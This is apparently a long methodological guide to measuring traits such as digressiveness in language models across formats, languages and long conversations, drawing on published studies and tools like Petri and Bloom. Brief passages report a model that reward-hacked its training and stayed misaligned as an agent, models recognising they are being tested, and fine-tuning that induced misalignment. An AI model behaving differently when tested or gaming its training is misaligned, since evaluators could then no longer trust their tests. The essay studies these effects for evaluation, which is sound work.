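A trait that shows in one format may be absent in another. The persona classifier from Open Character Training provides an example, though it is hard to interpret. Other researchers applied the classifier to the same three small models in ten of the personas. They had each model answer 300 ordinary chat messages, then tested it in an *agentic* setting, where a model carries out a task by calling tools. A long system prompt listed the tools, a user set the task, and the model worked through it with simulated tool results until it sent an email. The classifier read only the body of that email.

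The macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the personas) was between 0.86 and 0.94 in chat, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails. Guessing among the classifier's 11 labels would give about 0.09.

The personas may mostly disappear when a model has work to do, or the classifier may fail to detect them there. Character training used chat conversations, so the models may have learned the persona as a way of answering chat messages. The classifier also learned from chat answers. It had never seen an email, with its greeting, purpose and sign-off, and might miss sarcasm there that any reader would catch. Its score on emails rose from near chance for the untrained models to 0.18–0.26 after the first stage of character training, and higher still after the second. This shows that some of the persona reached the emails, but not how much the classifier missed.

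The emails may also have been the wrong place to look for sarcasm. A model that sends an email on a user's behalf has good reason to leave out its own jokes, but it might still be sarcastic when it reports back to the user.

Two further tests would help separate these explanations. People who know the personas could label the emails without being told which model wrote them. If they did much better than the classifier, the problem would lie with the classifier. The researchers could also ask the same models to write emails in an ordinary chat, without any tools. If the personas faded there too, the cause would be the email format rather than the agentic setting. For now, the result shows that a classifier score from chat doesn't predict the score in emails, but it doesn't show that the personas themselves became half as strong.

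Kaplan cites a case that doesn't rely on recognising a style. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Tests in the chat format alone would have missed this.

A model's settings can matter as much as the format. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to unrelated questions looked no worse than those of a version trained on correct advice, even when 75% of the training advice was harmful, and looked worse only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The model's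 reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it apparently wasn't hiding bad intentions behind good behaviour. This result comes from one small model with a deliberately induced fault, but testers should still record the reasoning setting along with the system prompt, and test both settings if users can choose between them.

A trait can also seem inconsistent across formats because some formats give it no chance to show. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned personas to five models and looked for them in questionnaires, personal stories, social media posts, single chat answers and short conversations. They measured consistency by entropy, which for a trait with two poles is 0 if every response shows the same pole and 1 if the responses are evenly split. If a model told to be happy seems happy in nine responses out of ten, its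 entropy is 0.47.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 for its happy and sad personas but 0.40 for its political ones. The higher score could mean that the political personas wavered, or that they had little reason to show, because the chat questions were about matters such as jobs, family and favourite music. Reusens and colleagues counted a neutral response as an even split, on the grounds that a persona has to be noticeable to be consistent, so their score combines the two cases. Separating them requires a rule for which turns are eligible, like the one on the digressiveness sheet.

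### When the language changes

Most tests are in English, but many users write in other languages. According to Digital Trends, researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire in English and Mandarin, 30 times in each language, for a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83 and 4.81.

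These two differences are tiny. Translating a statement also rewords it, and Tosato and colleagues' results suggest that rewording alone could shift a large model's average over 12 statements by about 0.09, which is more than either difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed more, with higher conscientiousness and less negative emotion in Mandarin. The study couldn't separate the effect of language from how the models interpreted the translated statements.

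Translation can't fully explain such shifts, though. According to UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, the chatbot's answers also changed when it talked to English speakers from different countries, following each country's stereotypes.

Differences in advice can be much larger than differences in self-description. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o read about a friend's symptoms, with the key message in English or Chinese. It rated the friend's depression almost the same, at 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, but its likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. A tester who compared only the depression ratings would have missed most of the change in the model's advice.

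The best evidence from ordinary requests is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy, were present in each conversation. The researchers reduced these values to four axes, including one from warmth to rigor and one from deference to caution. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, because Hindi speakers may ask for different things than Russian speakers do.

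Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan in Hindi and Russian could therefore get different impressions of how good it is. The three models also differed. On average, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the conversations follow a normal distribution, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one only about 61% of the time. Seeing a difference of that size in ordinary use takes a very large sample, but the difference matches what users and staff had said about the two models.

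The labels are the weak point because, as The Decoder notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so a model from the same family judged the conversations, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out bias between languages. If Sonnet reads polite Arabic phrases as warmer than their English equivalents, some of the measured difference comes from its labeling. The four axes also account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, so a narrow trait such as digressiveness could vary between languages without changing the scores on any axis.

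A tester comparing languages should have native speakers write or revise the prompts, because a word-for-word translation of the motorcycle remark might be stiff enough to look like part of the request. The tester should also check the judge separately in each language.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently because it has recognised the situation as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

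This shows what models can do when someone asks them, but not how often they consider unasked whether they are being tested, or whether they then change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also separates these abilities. In its experiments, all six open models examined distinguished internally between tests and real use.

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments that strengthen or suppress the activations linked to that recognition. Li and colleagues cite several, including work that Anthropic published in 2026, in which these changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. The interventions may also have other effects on the network, so the size of the effect in normal use is uncertain. Kaplan reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to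 recognise the evaluation.

Other results from 2026 are more reassuring. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change after fine-tuning as the others did. These findings don't contradict the activation experiments, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it. The risk that it will act on it is probably greatest for traits with an obviously right answer. A model trained to avoid flattery has learned what a good response to a flattery test looks like, but few developers have trained models to pass a test of digressiveness.

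Testers can make prompts harder to recognize as tests by making them resemble real messages. Neat dilemmas with two balanced options are easy to spot, as are users who never make a typing error or mention anything irrelevant. To check this, a tester can mix the prompts and the model's answers with real conversations and ask a model to tell them apart, ideally getting an AUROC close to 0.5. The real conversations should contain answers from the same model family as the one being tested. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude looked more like real use to every model that judged them, which would distort a comparison between Claude's test answers and another model's real ones.

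If the model's reasoning is readable, a judge can also look for remarks such as "this might be a test." *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a graded rubric that scores hesitant suspicion lower than confident recognition and also counts comments about being in a "sandbox". The tester can then compare how often the trait appears in answers with and without such remarks. The absence of remarks is weak evidence that a model is unaware of the test, since models that don't reason before answering mention being tested in under 1% of cases, whether or not they have recognised it.

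### A grid for digressiveness

The grid below varies the kind of task and the presence of a tempting detail, both of which could affect how often a model digresses. All of the prompts are invented.

| Task | Plain request | Request with a tempting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | "Help me word a complaint to my landlord about the broken boiler." | The same, plus "He's probably in the garage with his old motorcycles again." |
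| Explaining | "Why does bread dough need to rest before I shape it?" | The same, plus "My grandmother in Naples never bothered." |
| Deciding | "Should I fix my mortgage rate for two years or five?" | The same, plus "The bank is in that converted cinema on the high street." |
| Working with tools | "Compare these three quotes and email the cheapest supplier." | The same, but one quote has a note about the supplier's beehives |

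Each cell needs many different prompts, because a model might write at length about motorcycles but not about cinemas. Every model gets the same prompts, system prompt and reasoning setting, with no limit on length. In the last row, the evaluator should score the email and the model's report to the user separately, because a combined score could miss a rambling report when the email is businesslike. A tester whose users write in several languages can repeat the grid in each language.

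The plain requests show whether a model digresses without encouragement. If it digresses only when a request contains a tempting detail, the result is an if–then pattern, and a single overall rate would depend on the tester's choice of prompts. Suppose a model digresses in response to 2% of plain requests and 20% of tempting ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 11%, and a test with nine plain requests for every tempting one gives 3.8%. The tester should therefore report the rate for each kind of request, and calculate an overall rate only by weighting these rates by how often real users write each kind.

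## Measuring a trait across many turns

The prompts in the grid each produce a single reply, but someone who spends an hour with a chatbot may read thirty, and each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. Some features of a trait show only in a conversation of that kind:

- *Persistence*: whether a trait that shows in the first reply still shows in the twentieth.
- *Build-up*: whether the trait gets stronger as the conversation goes on.
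- *Yielding under repeated pressure*: whether a model that withstands one objection gives way to the third.
- *Recovery*: whether the model returns to its usual manner after something has disturbed it.
- *Adaptation*: whether the model takes on the user's manner, for example by rambling with a user who rambles.

To test any of these, a person or a program has to play the user. Controlling the user's messages more tightly makes models easier to compare but makes the conversation less like a real one.

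### Fixed scripts

Evaluators have the most control when they write all the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every model, so that only the replies differ. This suits tests of persistence, because no model gets an easier user than another.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used scripts of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. Seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, went through the scripts both with no persona and while playing eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In half of the scripts, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. The other half consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to the end, and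 gave the model the same test questions at each point.

The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more when the user was making ordinary requests. The models' Big Five answers moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same models gave without a persona. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished answers given with a persona from answers given without one.

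Models playing a character drifted back to their default manner instead of becoming erratic. This can look like an improvement, because they complied with more harmful requests at first and refused more of them as the character faded. With a mild trait, the drift would be hard to notice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor meant to teach by asking questions. If it went back to explaining, its answers could all still be correct.

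The content of a conversation mattered as well as its length. When asked what kind of drug crack is, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat refused to answer after 102 rounds of interview, but answered after 102 rounds of ordinary requests.

However, a scripted user can't react to what the model says. If the model asks when the boiler broke, the next message ignores the question, so a model that asks many questions will have a stranger conversation than one that asks none. This makes scripts a poor choice for measuring curiosity. They also can't show how a model's digressions affect what the user says next.

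### Simulated users

A simulated user, played by a second model, can answer questions, object or lose patience. However, the conversations are no longer identical, and they also reflect the second model's habits.

Lu and colleagues used simulated users to find out which conversations move a model away from its default Assistant persona. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user. The three tested models had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers measured how close the tested models' activations were to those of the default Assistant.

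The models stayed close to the default while they helped with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. All three models would have appeared stable in a test made up only of coding sessions.

The steady slide in the average curves may only reflect how the models responded to what the user had just written. Lu and colleagues tried to predict the position of each reply from the user's latest message alone. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before. If so, a user who confides a little more each time would produce a sloping curve even if earlier turns had no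 cumulative effect on the model.

To test whether an effect has built up over earlier turns, the tester has to keep the latest message the same. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did this by repeating their test questions, and the answers still changed with the length of the dialogue. Personas set by a system prompt therefore do wear off, but it is less clear that a default persona does.

Activations are also only indirect evidence of behaviour. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of their 275 roles in the first turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second turn (r = .39 to .52). But the *angel* and *demon* roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant shows that the persona has changed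 but not what it has changed into, so a tester still needs to read the replies.

Simulated users are particularly useful for studying adaptation, because the tester can choose their personalities. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) had GPT-4o mini play users with one of 100 pronounced personalities, such as "chronically cynical". Seven models played the other part in scenarios such as a car sale or a complaint, with no instructions about their own personality. Each model had 1,000 conversations of 20 messages, ten from each side. It answered a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire before each conversation, and again afterwards with the conversation still in its context.

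The more agreeable the user was, the more the chatbots' agreeableness scores rose (r = .38 on average). Conscientiousness followed the same pattern (r = .34). The chatbots' agreeableness also rose more with emotionally unstable users, which looked more like soothing than imitation. In a further test, instructing GPT-4o mini not to imitate the user did not significantly reduce its adaptation.

These scores are self-reports, so they don't establish that the chatbots behaved differently. A model that has just spent ten messages calming a customer may rate itself as agreeable because the transcript shows it being agreeable. The users were also caricatures, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect of an ordinary user is probably smaller. To test whether a model's digressiveness adapts to the user, a tester could have one simulated user stick to the point and another ramble, then count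 the model's digressions with each, excluding subjects that the rambling user raises.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates conversations with simulated users. The researcher describes a scenario or behaviour in ordinary language. As Anthropic explains, an "auditor" model plans a test and talks to the tested model over several turns, simulating any tools the scenario needs. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on several dimensions so that researchers can search for the most interesting cases. The Decoder reports that a pilot study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenario descriptions and a function for rolling a conversation back.

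Anthropic designed Petri to find worrying behaviour such as deception, and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It also covers less dramatic behaviour, such as sycophancy. But finding bad cases is different from estimating how often a mild trait appears in ordinary use. An auditor instructed to look for a trait may create conditions that make it unusually likely to appear. If the auditor can also go back and try another message, the share of transcripts that show the trait will depend partly on how many times it retries.

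An auditor told to "see whether the model digresses" might fill its own messages with tangents, and the model would then be following the auditor rather than digressing on its own. A score for the whole transcript is also too coarse, since one digression in 15 turns may hardly affect it.

A tester can adapt the tool by describing only the user and the task, without mentioning the trait, and by telling the auditor not to roll back. The judge should then apply the criteria sheet to each turn instead of giving one overall score.

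Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, is closer to this purpose. It generates many scenarios from a description of one behaviour to estimate how often and how strongly that behaviour appears. The estimate still depends on the mix of scenarios, just as the grid's result depended on the mix of plain and tempting requests.

### Questions that build on earlier answers

In chained questioning, each new question depends on the model's previous answers. The tester controls the method of questioning but can't know the questions in advance.

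In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) took the idea for their interviews from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. They interviewed 63 people and eight kinds of persona agent, which are models set up to stand in for real people in research. Each interview began with ten questions on topics such as age, work and family. They then asked forty follow-up questions, each based on earlier answers, and repeated the first ten.

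Some contradictions appeared only across several answers. One agent named its spouse, later said the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave a wedding date in 2018. Checking each answer only against the agent's written profile could miss this, because the profile may not mention a wedding.

The internal consistency score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of turns with a real answer and b is the share without a contradiction. The score is low if either share is low. People averaged 0.90, and the best group of agents averaged 0.81. An agent called Consistent LLM avoided contradictions in 96% of turns but gave a real answer in only 20%, so it scored 0.31. A tester who counted only contradictions would have rated it above the people. The criteria sheet excludes refusals from the eligible turns for the same reason.

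Kim and colleagues also repeated the first ten questions in a new conversation. The agent Consistent LLM gave consistent answers to only 31% of them, compared with 92% for the steadiest agent, DeepPersona. Because these changes appeared without a long conversation, the instability was at least partly in the agent itself. When a trait seems to drift, the tester should first measure how much it varies between the opening turns of separate conversations.

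PICON deliberately leaves out personality and style, because a person can be outgoing and still like staying at home, so its scores don't measure digressiveness or sycophancy. But its method can be adapted to test yielding, because an objection also has to respond to what the model has just said. Suppose the model gives a correct answer and the user objects up to three times without offering new evidence. Changing the answer may still be reasonable if an objection contains a good argument.

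The tester should report how often the model gives way at each objection, counting only the conversations in which it has held firm so far. If that rate is always 10%, for example, the model will have given way in 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of conversations by the third objection. The total rises because the model has had more chances to give way, even though the pressure isn't building up. If the rates are instead 10%, 20% and 35%, the total is 53% and the pressure does build up. A constant rate may still hide some build-up, because the conversations that remain are the ones in which the model was firmest to begin with.

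The kind of pressure should vary too, because a model that resists "my professor says you're wrong" may give way to "I really need you to be on my side." *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep track of a user's established preferences. Its conversations establish a preference, add ambiguous or passing remarks, and then apply pressure. The six kinds of pressure include appeals to authority, urgency, emotion and what other people think.

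### Real conversations

Testers can't control the user in transcripts of real conversations, but these transcripts are the only direct evidence of how a trait appears in ordinary use. Testers can also use them to decide how long a test should be. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that their dialogues of over 100 rounds were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. A trait that appears only in round 80 would affect very few WildChat users.

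A simple average over turns can be misleading because people decide when to stop, so later turns come only from longer conversations. Suppose a model digresses in 2% of turns in 80 conversations that end after five turns, and in 12% of turns in 20 conversations that run to fifteen. The average is 4% for turns 1 to 5 and 12% for turns 6 to 15. The rate seems to triple, although it didn't change within any conversation. Comparing early and late turns of the same conversations avoids this error.

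Researchers can replay old transcripts to a new model, as Xing and colleagues did when they checked their results on 600 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o mini read each conversation as if it had taken part and then filled in the questionnaire. It again seemed to match the user's personality, most clearly in extraversion (r = .38). Its scores also shifted less than they had with the simulated users. On the emotional stability scale, which runs from 10 to 50, the standard deviation of the shifts was 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 before.

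The smaller shifts are plausible, since real users are less extreme than caricatures. The correlation is weaker evidence. GPT-4o mini also inferred the users' personalities from the same transcripts, so misreading a transcript could affect both scores. It also hadn't written the earlier replies, and a model may imitate the style of the model that did. Replay is more useful for choosing realistic opening messages. The new model and a simulated user can then continue the conversation.

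### Asking the question in a copy

A tester could follow a trait by asking the same test question every few turns, but each question and answer would stay in the conversation and prime the later replies, as questionnaires do. In *branched probing*, the tester asks the question in a copy instead. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used this method to check whether simulated clients stayed in character:

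1. Before the conversation starts, put the probe to the model and keep the answer as a baseline.
2. At turn t, copy the whole history, including the system prompt.
3. Add the probe to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy.
4. Continue the original conversation as if nothing had happened.
5. Repeat with the same probe at later turns.

Luo and Laban measured drift with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. If E(A₀) is the embedding of the baseline answer and E(Aₜ) that of the answer at turn t, then

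driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)).

The drift is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. A larger drift means the answers differ more in meaning.

This is convenient when the tester has no better way of comparing answers, but it doesn't show what has changed. A client might mention its landlord when asked how it copes with stress, because the landlord has come up in the conversation. The measured drift would rise even though the client's character hadn't changed. SPASM's probes also rely on the client's description of itself, so the method has the problems of self-report.

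An ordinary request from the grid, such as the question about why bread dough needs to rest, is a better probe for digressiveness. The tester can score the answers with the criteria sheet and compare the rates of digression at turns 0 and 12. The tester can run many probes on one conversation by giving each probe its own copy of it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose their similar method because a separate long dialogue for every test question would have cost too much. But a hundred probes in copies of one conversation all share its history, so they show little about how the model behaves after other conversations.

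A probe about bread in the middle of a dispute with a landlord changes the subject abruptly, and the model may respond to the abruptness. It helps to introduce the probe with a phrase such as "Something else before we go on" and to use the same phrase every time, including at turn 0. The tester should also score the model's normal turns in the original conversation. If only the probes show drift, the change of subject may be responsible.

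### Level, slope, spread and return

Four quantities describe most of what happens to a trait over a conversation. The table shows invented results for digressiveness from 50 conversations of 12 turns each, with every turn eligible.

| Turns | Eligible turns | Turns with a digression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 5–8 | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 9–12 | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The *level* is the overall rate, here 42 out of 600, or 7%. The level alone doesn't show that the model digressed more than twice as often at the end as at the beginning.

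The *slope* is the change per turn. The midpoints of the first and last blocks are eight turns apart, and the rate rises by six percentage points between them, so the slope is 0.75 points per turn. A slope is a good summary only if the change is roughly steady, so the tester should plot the rates first. When Xing and colleagues gave Mistral Small 3 the questionnaire after each of its 30 replies, most of the change came in the first few exchanges. Extraversion and emotional stability settled within about five turns, while conscientiousness took up to ten. A straight line fitted to all 30 turns would wrongly suggest that the traits changed slowly throughout.

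Luo and Laban measure total drift as the area under the curve across all turns. This gives one number per conversation, which is useful for comparing two set-ups, but an early jump that fades can produce the same area as a late rise that continues.

Changes measured from a single starting score need careful interpretation. Xing and colleagues found that the chatbot's score before the conversation was among the best predictors of how much it shifted. Chance alone would produce some of this relationship, because an unusually high first score tends to be followed by a lower one. Measuring the baseline several times reduces this problem.

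The *spread* is how much conversations differ from one another. If the model had digressed independently at the rates in the table, about 21 of the 50 conversations would contain no digression. If the tester finds 35 such conversations instead, the 42 digressions are concentrated in the other 15, and the next step is to look for what those 15 have in common, such as a subject or a type of user. An average slope doesn't show the spread either, because it could come from a small rise in every conversation or a large rise in a few.

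*Return* measures how far the model recovers after a disturbance, such as a user who starts rambling. The tester makes two copies of a conversation at the same turn. In one, the user rambles for three messages and then goes back to plain requests. In the other, the user makes plain requests throughout. Suppose the digression rate reaches 25% during the rambling and falls to 9% three turns later, when the undisturbed copies are at 7%. The model has then recovered (25 − 9)/(25 − 7), or 89%, of the way. Using the rate from before the rambling as the baseline would give a lower figure if digressions were becoming more common anyway.

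Lu and colleagues' result suggests that a default persona should recover quickly once the user returns to practical requests, because the latest message influences the persona most. This experiment would test that prediction directly.

### Ruling out the user, lost context and length

A trait can seem to drift when the change comes from the simulated user. Chatbot training rewards helpful, cheerful behaviour, which makes models poor at playing people who are neither. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who may be "cured" after a single turn. If the tested model becomes more cheerful at the same time, it may only be responding to the patient.

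To control for this, the tester should repeat the conversations with different models as the user, as Lu and colleagues did, and keep only conclusions that hold for all of them. The tester should also check that the simulated user is consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues compare each of its lines with its instructions and its earlier lines, and check whether its answers to questions about its character stay the same. Training on measures like these reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. But this work also produced Consistent LLM, the agent that gave so few real answers in PICON. Although it hadn't trained for that kind of interview, the result shows that a simulated user can avoid contradicting itself and still be useless as a conversation partner. Testers should therefore also check that it responds to what the other model says.

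A simulated user may take over the chatbot's role and start giving advice, which Luo and Laban call *echoing*. With the usual way of recording the history, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. When the researchers instead labelled each earlier message "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to write, the raters found none. An LLM judge still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of conversations, so people should read a sample of the flagged conversations before the tester discards them.

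Loss of early context is another possible cause. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and if a conversation outgrows it, the system prompt or the first messages may drop out. The tester can check for this by comparing the length of the conversation with the window. Every dialogue in *Persistent Personas?* fitted within the window, and the personas still faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing history weakens the effect of the instructions even when the model can still read them. To test this, the tester can copy the conversation at a late turn and, in the copy, repeat the original instructions just before the probe. If the trait comes back, the model could still express it but had stopped following the instructions.

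Finally, models may change in any long conversation, whatever the topic. In the dialogues of ordinary requests, the quality of answers to general instructions eventually fell even for models without a persona. Someone who tested only models with personas might have blamed the personas. The control is a neutral conversation with the same number of turns and about the same number of words, followed by the same probe. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the coding conversations were the control. They also ran for up to 15 turns but caused little drift, so length alone can't explain the drift in the conversations about emotional problems.

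To test for digressiveness, the tester can ask the question about bread dough in a fresh conversation, after 12 turns with a user who keeps to the point, and after 12 turns of similar length with a user who rambles. If the model digresses in 4%, 5% and 12% of answers (illustrative figures), the conversation's length accounts for about one percentage point and the user's rambling for about seven. If the rates are 4%, 12% and 12%, the model digresses more in long conversations whether or not the user rambles.

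## Tracking topics in a conversation

Suppose a user wants help with a letter to her landlord. She mentions that she thinks his motorcycles are Italian, and the model replies with a paragraph about Italian motorcycles. Read alone, this is a good reply to her message, but the model had turned the conversation to motorcycles one turn earlier and still hasn't written the letter. To notice this, a tester has to track the topics through the conversation and record who changed them, when, and whether the model returned to the unfinished one.

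The sequence of topics can also distinguish models that have the same digression rate. For example, two models might each digress in one out of ten eligible turns, but one returns to the letter in its next reply, while the other continues the digression until the user asks about the letter.

No established benchmark appears to measure a model's traits by tracking topics. Dialogue researchers have long worked on *topic segmentation* (finding the points where a conversation changes subject), but mainly to help software summarise or search long conversations. The procedure below combines their methods with the criteria sheet for digressiveness. The parts have been tested separately, but the combination is unproven.

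### Dividing the conversation

A conversation of T messages has T − 1 gaps between neighbouring messages. For each gap, a person or a program decides whether the subject changes, which requires a rule about how big a change has to be to count. For example, a conversation about a broken boiler, a complaint letter and a deposit has one topic if "renting a flat" counts as a single topic, but three if topics are defined more narrowly.

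Many segmentation programs give each gap a score and mark a boundary wherever the score passes a threshold. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) reports that, across eight collections of dialogues, moving this threshold changed the measured accuracy more than switching methods did. Even methods that ignored meaning scored competitively if they produced about as many boundaries as the human annotators had.

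Estimates of how often people change the subject also differ widely. *MP2D* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of one change every 12 turns. *TIAGE* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found about 3.5 changes in casual chats averaging 15.6 messages, or one every four or five messages. The conversations were of different kinds, and the annotators may also have had different rules for what counts as a change. Comparing a model's rate with a published figure is therefore not very informative, and a tester should compare it with the rates of other models in the same conversations, using the same rule.

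For digressiveness, the criteria sheet defines the user's subject as what the user has asked for. Moving from the opening of the letter to its closing line therefore stays on the subject, but moving to motorcycles does not.

The tester should split each chatbot reply into paragraphs, or into sentences where a paragraph mixes subjects, and check for topic changes between these parts as well as between messages. The messages in TIAGE averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), but a chatbot may write several paragraphs at a time. If each reply gets only one label, a model that interrupts its answer with three sentences about motorcycles and then finishes it may appear never to have left the subject.

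A language model can divide the conversation into segments, but its boundaries may vary from run to run. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much information a discussion adds, runs its segmenter five times and combines the results by vote. Each proposed boundary counts as one vote for its own position and half a vote for each neighbouring position, so small disagreements between runs matter less. However, if the tester wants to know who changed the subject, counting votes only for the exact position is safer, because moving a boundary by one message can attribute the model's change of subject to the user. *CIG* also aims for segments of roughly 500 to 800 words, which would hide a two-sentence digression.

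### Labelling the model's turns

The most useful labels come from TIAGE. Xie and colleagues had 25 people label 7,861 messages from 500 chats, and two people independently judged whether each message changed the subject. They encouraged the annotators to read the two messages before and the two after, since a gradual change may become clear only from what follows. Many of the shifts began with a short comment on the old subject, so the message at first looked like an ordinary reply. An invented example is "That's a shame. Do you have any pets?"

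*Def-DTS* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) turns the five kinds of response described in the TIAGE guidelines into labels for a language model to apply. For each message, the model summarises up to two earlier messages and up to three later ones, picks a label, and uses the label to determine whether the topic has shifted. When the researchers left out the labels and had the model decide directly from its summaries, the F1 score on TIAGE fell from 0.70 to 0.52 (out of 1).

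For measuring digressiveness, four labels are enough. Three of them come from merging those in Def-DTS, and "return" is an addition.

| Label in Def-DTS | Meaning | Label for a model turn |
|---|---|---|
| Just comment | Comments on what came before without asking anything | Continue |
| Just answer | Answers the previous message | Continue |
| Develop topic | Moves to a similar subject or a part of the same one | Develop |
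| Introduce topic | Brings in a related but different subject | Introduce |
| Change topic | Changes the subject completely | Introduce |
| None | Goes back to an earlier request that is still open | Return |

Without the "return" label, a model that goes back to the letter would seem to have changed the subject a second time. A labeller who sees only the last two messages may not know about the letter, so the labeller needs a running list of the user's requests, each marked as open or finished.

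The tester must also record who began each shift. If the user asks about a new subject, the user began the shift, and the model's answer counts as continuing. If the user only mentions something in passing and the model makes it the subject, the model began the shift. When one reply contains several moves, the tester should record them all and count the turn as "introduce" if any passage introduces a subject.

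### A worked conversation

The invented conversation below has ten user messages and ten model replies. The tester planted the user's aside about motorcycles in turn 4 to see what the model would do with it.

| Turn | What the user does | What the model does | Label | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler | Asks when it broke | Continue | Yes |
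| 2 | Gives the date | Asks whether she has already told him | Continue | Yes |
| 3 | Mentions two text messages | Explains the legal deadline for repairs, which the letter should cite | Develop | Yes |
| 4 | Gives his address and adds that he restores old motorcycles | Describes how people restore motorcycles and asks which make he owns | Introduce | Yes |
| 5 | Guesses that they are Italian | Discusses Italian motorcycles | Continue | Yes |
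| 6 | Replies that she wouldn't know | Writes the letter | Return | Yes |
| 7 | Asks how to get her deposit back when she moves out | Explains the procedure | Continue | Yes |
| 8 | Asks whether a scratched floor will cost her money | Explains fair wear and tear, and how to photograph the floor as evidence | Develop | Yes |
| 9 | Thanks the model | Wishes her luck | Continue | No |
| 10 | Says goodbye | Says goodbye | Continue | No |

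Six turns continue, two develop, one introduces and one returns. The last two turns are not eligible because the user has no open request left. Three measures follow from the labels:

- *Digressions per eligible turn.* The model digresses once in eight eligible turns, so the rate is 1/8, or 12.5%.
- *The model's share of shifts.* The model began the shift to motorcycles and the user began the shift to the deposit, so the model's share is 1/2.
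- *Turns until return.* The model left the letter in turn 4 and went back to it in turn 6, so the return took two turns.

Turn 5 doesn't count as a second digression, because the model introduces nothing new in it. The extra turn on motorcycles adds to the time until return instead. Similarly, the model's share of shifts leaves out its return to the letter in turn 6. Including it would raise the share to 2/3 and make the model look worse for going back.

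The model's share of topic shifts depends heavily on the user. A single digression gives the model a share of 100% if the user never changes the subject, but only a small share if the user changes it often. Testers should therefore compare shares only between models that talked to the same simulated user.

Turns until return has a different problem. Some models never return, so an average over completed returns leaves out the worst cases. A fairer measure is the share of digressions after which the model returns within, say, three turns without a reminder. If the user has to ask for the letter, the return doesn't count. For illustration, suppose a model digresses 40 times and at least three more turns follow in 30 of those cases. If it returns unprompted within three turns in 24 of the 30, its return rate is 80%.

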